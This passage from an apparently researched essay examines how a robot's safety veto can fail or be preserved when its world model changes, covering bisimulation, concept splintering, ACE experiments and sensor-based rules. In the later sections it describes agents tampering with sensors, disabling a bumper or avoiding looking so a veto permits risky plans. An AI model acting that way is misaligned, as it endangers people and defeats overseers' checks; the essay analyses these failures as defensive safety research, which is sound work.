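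Some states also can't be told apart by structure alone. Suppose the robot works in one of two buildings with identical floor plans, and the designers have marked building 2 as open to the public and banned fast driving there. If the robot's sensors and movements work the same way in both, a translation that swaps the buildings scores the same as the correct one. The method ignores the names of states by design, and "open to the public" is just a name unless it affects what the robot senses or can do. This seems to us the most serious limit for a veto, because the trigger concept is often a distinction that matters to people but is of little use to the model.

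Some new states have no sensible old counterpart. The occupancy model can represent boxes sliding off a pallet, which the grid could not. But each column of φ must add up to 1, so the method has to assign the sliding boxes to some mixture of old states even though none of them fits. A large divergence in that column would serve as a warning only if someone had decided in advance what the veto should do about it.

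De Blanc suggests that programmers could specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before turning the agent on. This would also be useful for a veto, since people could look at each translation while the agent was still off. It would not help with an ontology nobody had anticipated.

### Guarantees that depend on labels

Later work on abstraction offers proof, which hill-climbing does not. Much of it concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), models with states, actions, transition probabilities and usually rewards. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) gives the usual exact definition of bisimulation for MDPs. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and if each action has the same probability of leading from either state to any given group of mutually bisimilar states.

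Bisimilar states satisfy the same logical formulas. This is half of the Hennessy-Milner theorem, which *Library-Grade Modal Logic* (Girlando and Montesi, 2026) includes in a library of computer-checked proofs. So if every new state were bisimilar to its old translation, a rule such as "never collide" would hold for a plan in the new model if and only if it held in the old one.

For a lapsed veto, however, the definition is circular, because it requires the two states to have the same labels. To show that a moving patch of high occupancy is bisimilar to a cell with a person in it, someone must first decide whether the patch counts as a person, which is the judgment the robot can no longer make. De Blanc's version compares sensor readings instead, so it doesn't need labels, but it also doesn't guarantee that the labels carry over to the new states.

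*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the result a translated veto needs. It proves that a shield computed on a coarse model keeps an agent safe, to the required probability, when the agent acts in the detailed model. A second theorem covers transition probabilities estimated from data. In the paper's experiments, these shields met the required level of safety, while shields built from single best estimates often fell short when data were limited. But the theorems apply only if all the detailed states that map to one coarse state have the same safety labels, the same available actions, and the same possible probabilities of moving to every other coarse state.

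Even the corridor fails this test. A map from five squares to four would have to merge at least two of them, and no pair can be merged. New squares 2 and 3 can't be, for example, because a step left reaches the end from square 2 but not from square 3. The other nine pairs fail for similar reasons.

Approximate versions tolerate small differences between states. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2026) gives an example in which two states are at a distance of 0.05, so the value of any formula in the logic differs between them by at most 0.05. One such value is the probability of ever reaching a state with a given label. A veto meant to block risks above 8% could then apply a 3% threshold to the translated state and still catch all of them. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) bounds the error in the probability of reaching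 a state by a given time, but leaves open how well its notion of bisimulation preserves more general logical properties.

These bounds can be weak where a veto needs them most. Delgrange and colleagues bound the average distance between a state and its representation in a learned model by

(*L*_R + γ*L*_P)/(1 − γ),

where *L*_R and *L*_P are the average errors in rewards and transitions and γ is the discount on later steps. With γ = 0.99, no error in rewards and a transition error of 0.001, the bound is about 0.1. That average is taken over the states the agent visits. For two particular states with the same representation, the bound is multiplied by the sum of 1 over each one's visiting frequency. If the agent spends a thousandth of its time in each, the result is about 200, which is useless as a limit on a difference between probabilities. An agent with a working veto hardly ever visits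 the forbidden states, so it has the least evidence about the part of the translation that the veto relies on. And this paper, too, assumes that the representation preserves labels.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a case much like our warehouse. A delivery robot trained in the main corridor finds a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts drive there, and the robot has never seen them. Delgrange argues that the robot should update its estimates of abstraction error as it learns and treat such a route as uncertified. This is a research agenda and does not yet include a finished method.

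Averaging can also hide a danger when a translation merges states. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) give an example that merges two states. One action has a 10% chance of leading to a third state from the first and no chance from the second. An averaged model gives 5%, while an interval model keeps the range from 0 to 10%. If the third state were forbidden, a veto with a 7% threshold would permit the action using the average and block it using the top of the range. The paper proves that the averaged model guarantees nothing about the true probability of reaching a target, whereas the interval model's best and worst cases always enclose it. Its definitions also keep target and non-target states in separate groups, mainly for simplicity. The translated middle square in the corridor mixes target and non-target states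 when only one of the old squares is forbidden.

### Preserving rewards and causes

An MDP homomorphism translates actions as well as states, so it could in principle be used when an agent gets new motors. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines a homomorphism as a pair of maps that preserve rewards and transition probabilities. According to *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026), the translation also preserves optimal policies. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proposes a looser kind of abstraction that includes homomorphisms and bisimulations as special cases, again with the aim of keeping behaviour close to reward-optimal.

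That aim is a poor fit for a veto. Suppose two aisles are equally long, only one has a worker in it, and the robot's reward depends only on delivery times. If the model predicts that the robot would get through both at the same speed, a homomorphism may merge them, and the veto must then block both or neither. Designers can also require the maps to preserve the veto's labels, but then they need labels in both models, as before.

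Causal abstraction requires a detailed model and a simpler one to agree about interventions. Changing something in the detailed model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the simpler model. Both *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) build on this requirement. For the robot, adding a person to a cell of the grid and adding the corresponding patch to the occupancy model should have the same effect on predicted collisions. This is a better test than correlation because it can distinguish people from things that tend to be near them.

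But passing this test proves little if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. In their experiments, on a task of working out who receives something in a sentence, such maps made language models with random, untrained weights match the algorithm with 100% accuracy under interventions. A sufficiently flexible φ might likewise appear to find people in a model that has learned nothing about them. Allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, avoids this problem but could miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way.

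*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a more hopeful result about when a translation must exist between two agents that predict the same observations using different internal concepts. Suppose either of two cameras is enough by itself to tell whether someone is in aisle 4, and the state of the robot's new model accounts for everything the two cameras' images have in common. Then, by the paper's first theorem, the new state determines whether someone is in the aisle, whatever concepts the model uses. The theorem tolerates small errors in both conditions, but a shelf that hides the worker from one camera would violate the first. The theorem also assumes that the old and new models make the same predictions, which isn't quite true here because the robot adopted the new model for its better predictions. And the theorem only shows that a suitable labelling function exists, so someone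 still has to find it.

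## When one old concept divides into several

A robot that looks for a labelling function in its new model may find several that fit every old case. Suppose everyone who walked the warehouse floor while the robot used its grid model wore an orange vest. If the new model represents colour and shape, the robot could define "person" as either "orange" or "human-shaped", and both definitions would pick out exactly the people the old veto protected. They would give different results only in cases that never came up, such as a visitor without a vest or a vest hanging on a hook.

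Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown "splintering". In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 18), he gives temperature as an example. One successor to the everyday concept is the physicist's definition, the rate at which a system's energy changes with its entropy, and another is how hot something feels. Newtonian concepts such as inertial mass, by contrast, had more or less one way to carry over into relativity. Armstrong's formal account concerns reward functions, which score outcomes for an agent. The applications to vetoes below are ours.

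### Refinement and refactoring

Armstrong describes a model as three things, *M* = {*F*, *E*, *Q*}. *F* is the set of features, such as the pressure of a gas or the colour of an object. *E* is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values that the model covers. *Q* is a probability distribution that gives the chance of some facts given others. In a model of an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, *E* covers ordinary conditions, and *Q* expresses the gas law, so any three features determine the fourth.

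A second model *M*\* = {*F*\*, *E*\*, *Q*\*} refines the first if it covers at least the same environments and does at least as well on them, by some mix of accuracy and simplicity. A map *q* takes some of the new environments, a set called *E*\*₀, to the old ones, and every old environment must have at least one new counterpart. Van der Waals's gas law, for example, adds a feature for the volume that the molecules themselves take up, which differs from gas to gas. The map *q* drops that feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure map to a single environment in the old model. Like de Blanc's φ, *q* runs from new to old, but it assigns one definite old environment to each new one in *E*\*₀, which need not include every new environment.

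Now let *R* be a reward function defined on the old features. A refactoring of *R* is a reward function *R*\* on the new features such that

*R*\*(*e*) = *R*(*q*(*e*)) for every *e* in *E*\*₀.

This determines *R*\* wherever a new environment has an old counterpart and leaves it unconstrained everywhere else. Armstrong therefore looks for natural refactorings, which match *R* closely on the old environments and have a simple definition in terms of the new features. If *R* has several natural refactorings that differ substantially, the refinement splinters *R*. The same definitions work for a veto if we replace the reward with a function that returns "permit" or "block".

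Armstrong admits that "simple", "closely" and "substantially" are vague, and he suggests measuring degrees of splintering instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. He also told AXRP that he wasn't sure the formalism was useful except as a tool for thinking. The formalism is general enough to describe any change of ontology, so it is easy to invent examples in which extending a concept works and others in which it fails.

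### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong borrows a made-up example from Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. The old model has features only for colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. A new model adds shape and glow.

The agent can now count rubes by counting red objects, smooth objects, cubes or objects that don't glow. Any weighted sum of these counts whose weights add up to 1 is also a refactoring. But the concept hasn't splintered yet, because all these definitions give the same count for every collection of objects that is possible under the new model. A new feature gives the agent more ways to define the old concept, which is harmless until the definitions give different answers about something that might happen.

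Dividing an old feature more finely can also be harmless. If some rubes turn out to be reddish purple and some bleggs bluish purple, the agent can count the red and reddish purple objects together and get the old total.

Some refactorings are odd, though. Armstrong considers this one:

score = cube + 0.5 × smooth + 0.5 × dark − red,

where each feature is 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't. A rube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a blegg scores 0, which is correct, even though red counts against an object. It stays correct if the agent can see only an object's colour, because the model infers that anything red is also smooth, dark and a cube. Now take a veto that protects every object with a score of at least 0.5, and let the features come apart. A red cube that is furry and glows scores 0, so the robot may crush it, while a blue cube with the same fur and glow scores 1 and is safe.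 Nobody would have seen this coming from the veto's record on ordinary rubes.

Armstrong treats splintering as a matter of degree, partly because of rare exceptions. Suppose the new model allows for a single furry rube among a billion ordinary rubes and a trillion bleggs. Counting red objects and counting smooth ones now give totals that differ by one. That difference hardly affects a reward, so it makes sense to say the concept has barely splintered. We don't think the same reasoning applies to a veto, since the one exception may be exactly what the veto is there to protect. A better measure for a veto would count the plans on which the readings of the concept differ and weight each by the harm at stake.

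### A veto on crushing rubes

Suppose designers give a sorting robot the veto "never crush a rube" when every object is either a rube (a red cube) or a blegg (a blue egg). The robot then receives 100 objects, in numbers we made up for illustration: 40 red cubes, 40 blue eggs, 10 red eggs and 10 blue cubes. Reading "rube" as "red" protects 50 objects, and reading it as "cube" also protects 50. The two readings differ on the 20 red eggs and blue cubes.

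The robot could protect whatever either reading covers, or only what both cover. If the designers really cared about shape, the four rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Objects protected | Cubes left unprotected | Eggs protected needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Cube | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 40 | 10 | 0 |

If they cared about colour, the first two rows would swap roles, but "either" would still protect everything that mattered. It causes ten needless refusals, which seems a good tradeoff here.

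The cautious rule blocks many more actions as the number of readings grows. Suppose there are four features, each true of half the objects and independent of the others. The chance that an object has none of them is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, so the cautious rule, which protects any object with at least one feature, blocks the crushing of about 94% of objects. The permissive rule, which requires all four features, protects only about 6%. Requiring any two protects 69%, but still misses one in eight of the objects that have the feature the designers cared about. Full independence is an extreme assumption, since the features of most concepts remain partly correlated, but it shows why caution alone won't fix a veto whose underlying concept has splintered badly.

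Goals are easier to combine. Armstrong discusses an AI trained on videos of happy people, so that its reward might refer to happy people or to videos of them. He told AXRP that adding the logarithms of the candidate rewards tends to work at least roughly. Because the logarithm falls steeply as a quantity approaches zero, the agent can't neglect either candidate, so it produces many videos but also many happy people. Armstrong called this method a placeholder and acknowledged that it fails when two candidates are opposed.

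A veto can't compromise between readings by producing some of each. Each reading added to a cautious veto rules out more plans. If one reading protects cubes and another protects eggs, the robot can't crush anything.

The cautious rule also works only if the list includes the right reading. If the designers protected rubes because palladium is expensive, neither the colour reading nor the shape reading would protect a blue egg filled with palladium. Armstrong considers this the larger problem for goals too. In the AXRP interview, he said that people worry too much about how an AI would choose among readings, when most of the difficulty is getting a good one among the candidates. He saw asking a human to choose as a stopgap for current systems.

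### Why translations should start from the original cases

An agent may change its model many times. Armstrong shows that translating the veto from its previous version at each change can hide splintering, because natural refactoring is not transitive. Two natural steps in a row don't necessarily make a natural step from the first model to the last.

Suppose that in the training environment all red objects are cubes and all blue objects are eggs, and that the agent's model represents only colour. The reward counts red objects. The agent first moves to a general environment, where colour and shape are independent, but keeps its colour-only model. "Count red objects" carries over, with no competing candidate. The agent then adds shape to its model. Because this environment contains both red eggs and blue cubes, "count cubes" no longer matches the reward, and "count red objects" is again the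 only natural refactoring.

But if the agent goes from the first model to the last in one step, it finds two natural refactorings. The training cases contained only red cubes and blue eggs, so "red" and "cube" fit them equally well. When the agent went through the intermediate model, it settled on colour only because that model could not represent shape. If the agent had learned about shape while still in the training environment, it would have noticed both readings and later seen them diverge.

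In the batch of 100 objects, a veto translated step by step would protect the 50 red ones and report no ambiguity, and ten blue cubes would be crushed. A veto derived afresh from the original cases would flag 20 objects as doubtful. For rewards, Armstrong advises looking for splintering directly from the training environment. The same advice suits a veto, which should be derived again from its original cases after every shift in the agent's concepts.

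To follow it, the designers have to keep the cases in a form that a later model can interpret. If they stored only the old model's description, "red, smooth", the new model can't determine whether the object was a cube. With raw camera recordings it could, provided it can still read the format. If someone later rules that blue cubes count as rubes, the designers should add that decision to the stored cases, or the next derivation will omit it.

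### Questions the old concept never settled

Sometimes people know the right answer and the agent doesn't, as when a robot meets a worker without a vest. More examples would fix that. Armstrong distinguishes this from cases where people's own concept has split into several, and they have no existing answer for feedback to reveal.

Suppose the diamond maker from Yudkowsky's thought experiment is allowed to accept nuclear physics. It can redefine a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons. Most such nuclei have six neutrons, but those of carbon-14 have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, although it is heavier and slowly decays into nitrogen. The old concept of carbon didn't mention neutrons, so it doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. "Six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both simple definitions that fit nearly all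 the old samples, and a map between the old and new models can't determine which the designers wanted.

The answer matters little for diamonds, but it matters for a veto on harming persons if a new model describes minds by their parts and abilities instead of treating each person as a single thing. One definition of "person" might require planning, empathy and language with nested structure, and another only planning and empathy. If the veto's original cases were all healthy adults, both definitions fit them perfectly. The second includes chimpanzees, which can plan and feel empathy. The first excludes them because they don't use language with nested structure, and it would also exclude human infants.

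Even if everyone agreed about what chimpanzee brains contain and what chimpanzees can do, people would still disagree about how much protection chimpanzees deserve. Whoever writes the new definition decides that question, perhaps without noticing. An agent that picks the simpler definition decides it by a rule that has nothing to do with morality.

Armstrong made a related point about human rights on AXRP. He said they have been fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is reasonably clear, and that some of the fiercest disputes concern embryos and foetuses, where the line is unclear. If Neanderthals had survived in large numbers, the concept would be much harder to apply. He suggested that people could draw the boundary widely or avoid creating the troublesome cases. The designers of a veto could do either, though they can avoid creating such cases only if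 they foresee them.

Old concepts can also make a veto fire too often. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) note in *Concept Extrapolation* that people once defined death as the heart stopping. This worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain always went together. Medicine later separated them, and a police AI with the old concept would arrest heart transplant surgeons. A veto on causing death that used the same concept would likewise block the operation. Doctors now generally use brain death, and Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to shift again if anyone learns to repair brains. They recommend extending a concept in a way that preserves as much of its meaning as possible, which is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which parts of the meaning matter most when they conflict.

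### Objections to Armstrong's account

One commenter on the proposal objected that Armstrong had treated two problems as one. Suppose engineers train a classifier on black cats and white dogs, and it learns to tell them apart by colour. It then fails on a white cat, although its features haven't changed. The commenter argued that encountering an unfamiliar input like this differs from splintering, which the system causes itself when it revises its model.

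Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case might help with the other. The commenter replied that it matters for prevention. Engineers can keep unfamiliar inputs away by controlling the environment, but they have to change the learning system itself to prevent dangerous revisions. The commenter agreed that once the trouble has started, the remedies, such as switching the agent off, may be much the same. Armstrong said he was most interested in what an agent could do for itself at that point. In an AXRP interview, he placed both problems on one continuum, from a repainted car to an extreme change of ontology.

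We think the commenter is right about vetoes, because better classification could have helped the Uber car but not the warehouse robot. But in both situations, several readings can fit the old cases, so Armstrong's analysis applies to either once the agent has candidate readings to compare.

The same commenter doubted that any measure of uncertainty would catch every bad situation before it did harm. Such measures suppress many kinds of failure, but they give no guarantee. Armstrong answered that he wanted to automate how an agent navigates these situations, and that detection was one part of this and a matter of degree. This doesn't really answer the objection, which is serious for a veto. An agent that misses one splintered concept in a hundred may pursue its goals well enough, but the people the veto was supposed to protect could be in that one case.

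Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, raised a third difficulty: every concept might always be splintering. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. So any value has one reading that stays the same tomorrow and another that reverses once the blockchain is one block longer.

Armstrong agreed that it does, but said that few of the possible readings are useful or acceptable. He argued that arbitrary reversals would tend to cancel out, because for every reading that suddenly reverses a value there is another that suddenly doubles its weight. Filan pointed out that the average of a value and its opposite is zero, which would leave the agent indifferent. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity and to evidence about people's preferences, since hardly anyone wants their values to flip for no reason.

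Arbitrary readings can't cancel each other out when a veto protects whatever any reading covers. A single reading that protects every object from tomorrow onwards would stop the robot, regardless of the other readings. A cautious veto therefore needs a filter that removes the absurd readings first, and the filter will include some human judgment about which features could matter.

### Experiments on extending concepts

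Experimenters have mostly studied the problem with classifiers, using data in which two features always occur together during training but not afterwards. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) calls this a complete spurious correlation, because the unintended rule agrees with the true one on every training example. (OOD, or "out of distribution", describes data unlike the training data.) *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) introduced an early method, DivDis, which trains one network with several output classifiers, or heads. All the heads must fit the labelled data, but a penalty encourages them to make statistically independent predictions on new, unlabelled data. A person can then pick the head that has learned the intended concept.

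Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, developed a related algorithm called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ACE on a simple platform game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere.

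A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, barely better than the 55.50% achieved by a crude program that always moved or jumped right. In one level the standard agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. ACE used the first 50 time steps of 50 new levels, with no information about rewards, to produce two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to the coin and the right-hand end. An agent that maximised the average of the two got the coin 65.42% of the time. When a person indicated which of two images showed the real goal, an agent trained on that candidate got the coin 71.70% of the time.

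Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong had made good progress with half as many new examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none. The experiment shows that an agent can recover an interpretation of its goal that it did not learn in training. The averaging agent is the experiment's closest equivalent to a cautious veto. It still missed the coin in about a third of the levels, although some of those failures were probably due to poor play rather than a misunderstood goal.

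*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ACE for classifiers. The algorithm trains two heads on the labelled data. It then finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads already lean most strongly towards disagreeing, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. During training, one head may settle on colour and the other on shape. Unlike DivDis, ACE does not train the heads on unlabelled examples where they agree.

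ACE requires users to specify the minimum share of new examples on which the concepts disagree. In our batch of 100 objects, the true share is 20%. With a minimum of 10%, ACE would look for five objects that are red but not cubes and five that are cubes but not red, and there are enough of both. With a minimum of 50%, it would look for 25 of each. Only ten of each exist, so it would train on at least 30 objects that have a wrong label for one of the heads. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts gets the best possible score exactly when the assumed minimum for each kind of disagreement is no higher than the true rate.

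Their experiments on six sets of images and text support this. ACE with a minimum of 50% beat the other methods when the concepts disagreed on at least half of the new data, but did badly when they disagreed less often. The version with a minimum of 10% did best when the concepts disagreed on 10% of the new data, the lowest rate they tried. A veto may face much rarer disagreements than the experiments cover, such as one visitor without a vest in thousands of images.

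They also used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds usually appear against water and land birds against land, with some exceptions in the training data. The heads received only labels for the type of bird:

| Method | Type of bird correct | Background correct | Type of bird correct, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
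| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE learned to recognise the background almost as well as the bird without any background labels, which suggests that it had separated the two concepts. The last column matters more for a veto because it gives the accuracy for the hardest combination of bird and background. Even the best method classified only 70.9% of those pictures correctly.

In the test closest to a veto, a model had to tell good outcomes from ones an AI agent had faked by tampering with the measurements. Daniels and colleagues trained the classifier to answer "not real" wherever the two readings disagreed, which is the cautious rule again. On a task about a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best method, which looks for traces of tampering and ranks a real outcome above a fake one 98.5% of the time. On a second task about short stories, ACE beat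 every method except that one. ACE didn't use the untrusted measurements, so it might be useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no traces.

All these tests change the data but keep the learning system's inputs the same. They are closer to the commenter's white cat example than to the warehouse robot's switch to an occupancy model, so good results on them are only indirect evidence that a veto could keep working after such a switch.

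The methods also have weaknesses on the tasks they were designed for. Daniels and colleagues report that the heads may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, and that their way of estimating the minimum rate is somewhat ad hoc. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that similar methods depend heavily on the underlying learning algorithm. Using the second-best algorithm lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and generating more candidate readings did not solve the problem. With more candidates, a cautious veto would refuse more actions needlessly, with no assurance that the right reading was among them.

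A newer technique looks for sub-concepts within a concept before new situations make the distinction necessary. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) starts with a network trained to recognise labelled concepts and collects its internal representations of one of them. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks these down into a small number of active features per example. Each feature becomes a candidate sub-concept, which people can interpret by looking at the training examples that activate it most strongly. Designers could use this to discover that "person" in their training data included people standing, kneeling and sitting. The technique would probably not separate "red" from "cube" if every red object in the data was a cube, because nothing in the examples would distinguish the two.

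A theorem in *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect that limit. Two models that agree on every observed attribute can still disagree on unobserved ones, unless some structural assumption ties the unobserved attributes to the observed ones. For the sorting robot, one such assumption would be that shape matters and colour doesn't. The robot can't get this assumption from the red cubes and blue eggs, so it has to come from the designers or from new evidence about what they wanted.

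## Specifying a veto by sensors, causes or widely shared concepts

The methods so far start with a veto written for one world model and try to carry it over to the next. Designers could instead state the veto so that less of it depends on any one model. There are four main ways to do this:

| The veto refers to | What stays fixed | What the agent looks up after a shift | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
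| Sensor readings and motor commands | The rule and the format of the readings | The readings that the new model predicts | The readings are only a proxy for the harm |
| Whatever fits a description | The description and a search program | The part of the new model that fits | Nothing fits, or several things do |
| The cause of stored examples | The examples | Their cause, according to the new model | Every example has many causes |
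| A concept any good model contains | The concept | Where the new model keeps it | The new model may not contain it |

### Sensor readings and motor commands

A robot that replaces its world model usually keeps its sensors and motors. Suppose the warehouse robot has a bumper that measures force. A veto on any plan predicted to push the bumper's reading above 50 newtons does not depend on the concepts of person or occupancy, so it works with any model that can predict the reading. A veto on driving the wheels faster than two metres a second needs no prediction, because the plan contains the motor commands.

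Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the case for this approach with reward functions. A learning system may store its predicted states in a format that nobody can interpret. Holtman's designers need only two functions: *sr*, which extracts the sensor readings from a real state of the world, and *srp*, which extracts the predicted readings from a state of the model. The model counts as reasonable if

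P(*sr*(real state) ≈ *srp*(model state)) = 1

for every starting state and every action, both before and after the action. The reward function then uses only the output of *srp*, and the rest of the model can be almost a black box.

After an ontology shift, the designers need a new *srp*. It is much easier to check than a new labelling function for "person", because the designers can let the robot drive around and compare the predicted readings with the actual ones.

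However, such a test covers only what the robot actually does. Holtman points out that a model could match every past observation by storing them all in a giant lookup table, and still be useless for any new action. Preferring simpler models usually prevents this, especially if the record includes random exploration. But people don't want a robot to cause collisions at random, so the model has the least data for the predictions that a veto needs.

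De Blanc objected to sensor-level goals because a reading is only a proxy for what designers care about. Holtman gives the example of an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips and sends the total to the agent's computer. The agent can raise the total by making paperclips, altering the sensor, or altering the computer so that a higher number appears in its input registers. If tampering could produce a reading of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, even a 1% chance of success would give it a higher expected reward than making paperclips.

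A veto gives the robot less incentive to tamper with its sensors, because it doesn't reward any reading. Tampering gains the robot only the benefit of plans the veto would have blocked. In our earlier example, the route through aisle 4 saved 25 seconds. If the robot disconnected its bumper, the predicted force would be zero and the veto would permit every route. If disconnecting it took ten seconds, the robot would save 15 seconds on that delivery and 25 seconds on later ones. A planner that considers such plans therefore has a modest reason to choose them.

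Holtman suggests several defences. The designers can cap the reward at, say, 5,000 paperclips per time step, which limits the total value of tampering to some amount *B*. They can also put burglar alarms around the sensor and the computer and subtract β*B* for setting one off. If the agent has a 99% chance of tampering unnoticed and β = 200, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200*B* = 2*B*, which is more than the agent could gain. A third defence is a honeypot, a button that gives a large reward and has weaker penalties around it. An agent that learns to fool the alarms should go for the button first, and pressing it shuts the agent down. Designers of a veto could instead forbid any plan predicted to set off an alarm, but this is another sensor-level rule and works only as well as the alarms do.

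Coverage is a bigger problem for vetoes. The bumper won't register boxes that slide off a pallet and hit someone in the next aisle. A camera would show the accident, but no single pixel value means "person", so a rule about camera images needs an image classifier. It also needs a world model that predicts images, and the occupancy model doesn't. Sensor-level vetoes seem best suited to harms that a sensor measures directly, such as excessive force or heat.

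### A search that runs again on each new model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world, because an agent whose goals are defined by its sensor readings may deceive itself. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau had imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations. Suppose the box yields a reward of 1 at every step and working without it yields 0.8. If the agent believes with probability *p* that the box works, using it is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*). Using the box is therefore worth more once *p* exceeds 5/6, and the agent can explore until it is that sure.

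In Hibbard's design, the agent learns a model, then computes utility from the model's hidden states. Since the designers can't know in advance what the model will contain, they write a specification, and the agent searches the model for a structure that matches it. To specify a person, they might supply a name, an address and some photographs. The agent can repeat the search as it learns, and the specification may then match a different structure.

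Hibbard gives an example with three on-off variables, of which the agent can observe two. The specification is "the variable that is not observed", and the agent earns 1 whenever it sets a switch to match that variable. The agent can also overwrite its own observations, but Hibbard proves that it won't. The variables change by a rule that fails at random 1% of the time, so the agent needs fresh observations to keep guessing the unobserved variable correctly. If the rule never failed, the agent would lose this reason to preserve its observations once it had learned the rule.

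A veto doesn't give the agent this motive, and may give it a motive to stay ignorant. Suppose there is someone in aisle 4 on 3% of trips, and the veto blocks any route with more than a 5% chance of hitting a person. If the robot looks down the aisle and finds someone, it has to go around. If it never looks, it puts the risk at 3% on every trip, and the veto always lets it through. Basing the veto on the model's beliefs removes the incentive to fake the readings, because the robot knows that a faked reading doesn't move anyone out of the aisle. But the incentive not to look remains, so designers would have to separately require the robot to look.

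The diamond maker shows what a specification might contain. Its designers could describe a carbon atom as six particles of one kind near six of a second and six of a third, and diamond as these atoms, each bound to four others in a tetrahedral arrangement. A program could search any sufficiently readable model for this pattern, whether the model stores carbon as category 12 or category 803,844, and repeat the search after every update. The description would exclude carbon-14, which has eight neutrons rather than six, even if its writer had never considered that borderline case.

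Most of the difficulty lies in making the agent's model "sufficiently readable". If the agent may adopt any computer program that predicts its observations, no general method exists for finding carbon in that program. The best predictor might even simulate a civilisation whose scientists work out what the agent will see next, and the search would then have to find the concept of diamond in their thoughts. Designers could restrict the agent to models built from objects and causal relations, but the agent may then predict less accurately, and such a model can still simulate something in another format.

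Engineers already use a simple version of the search where the format is fixed. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests household agents in simulated homes, using safety rules that contain placeholders. One template requires that if a "dangerous appliance" is on, it must eventually be off. A database written by human experts tags kinds of object as dangerous appliances, flammable, liquid and so on. If a home contains a stove and a washing machine, both tagged as dangerous appliances, the software fills in the template for each. SENTINEL uses these templates only for testing, but a veto could use them too, and a new kind of appliance would need only a tag.

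The templates depend on a list of tagged objects, and Zhan and colleagues assume the simulator provides the labelling function. If the warehouse robot's occupancy model replaced that list, the software would find no objects to put in the templates and would produce no rules. A veto built this way should therefore treat an empty search as a fault.

The robot might instead rewrite the rules itself. Zhan and colleagues asked language models to translate safety rules from English into temporal logic. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, produced an equivalent formula 84.5% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 71.4% of the time. These error rates are far too high for a veto that nobody checks, although newer models would probably do better.

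The model's level of detail also matters. GPT-5.5's plans obeyed the safety rules in 89.9% of cases when the software checked them as lists of steps, and in 67.3% when it checked detailed simulations of the agent's actions on a different set of tasks. A list of steps doesn't show that a phone will end up close enough to the sink to get wet. A more detailed model can therefore improve a veto, provided that the search still finds the phone and the water.

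Hibbard accepts that a specification may match nothing or several things in the learned model. The agent then either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. If the specification were for a veto, the warehouse robot would keep making deliveries while it searched for a match.

### Pointing at the cause of examples

Designers can store recordings of people and have the veto protect "whatever caused these", instead of describing a person. The description then comes from the agent's new model. This is close to how the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained what words like "water" refer to in the 1970s.

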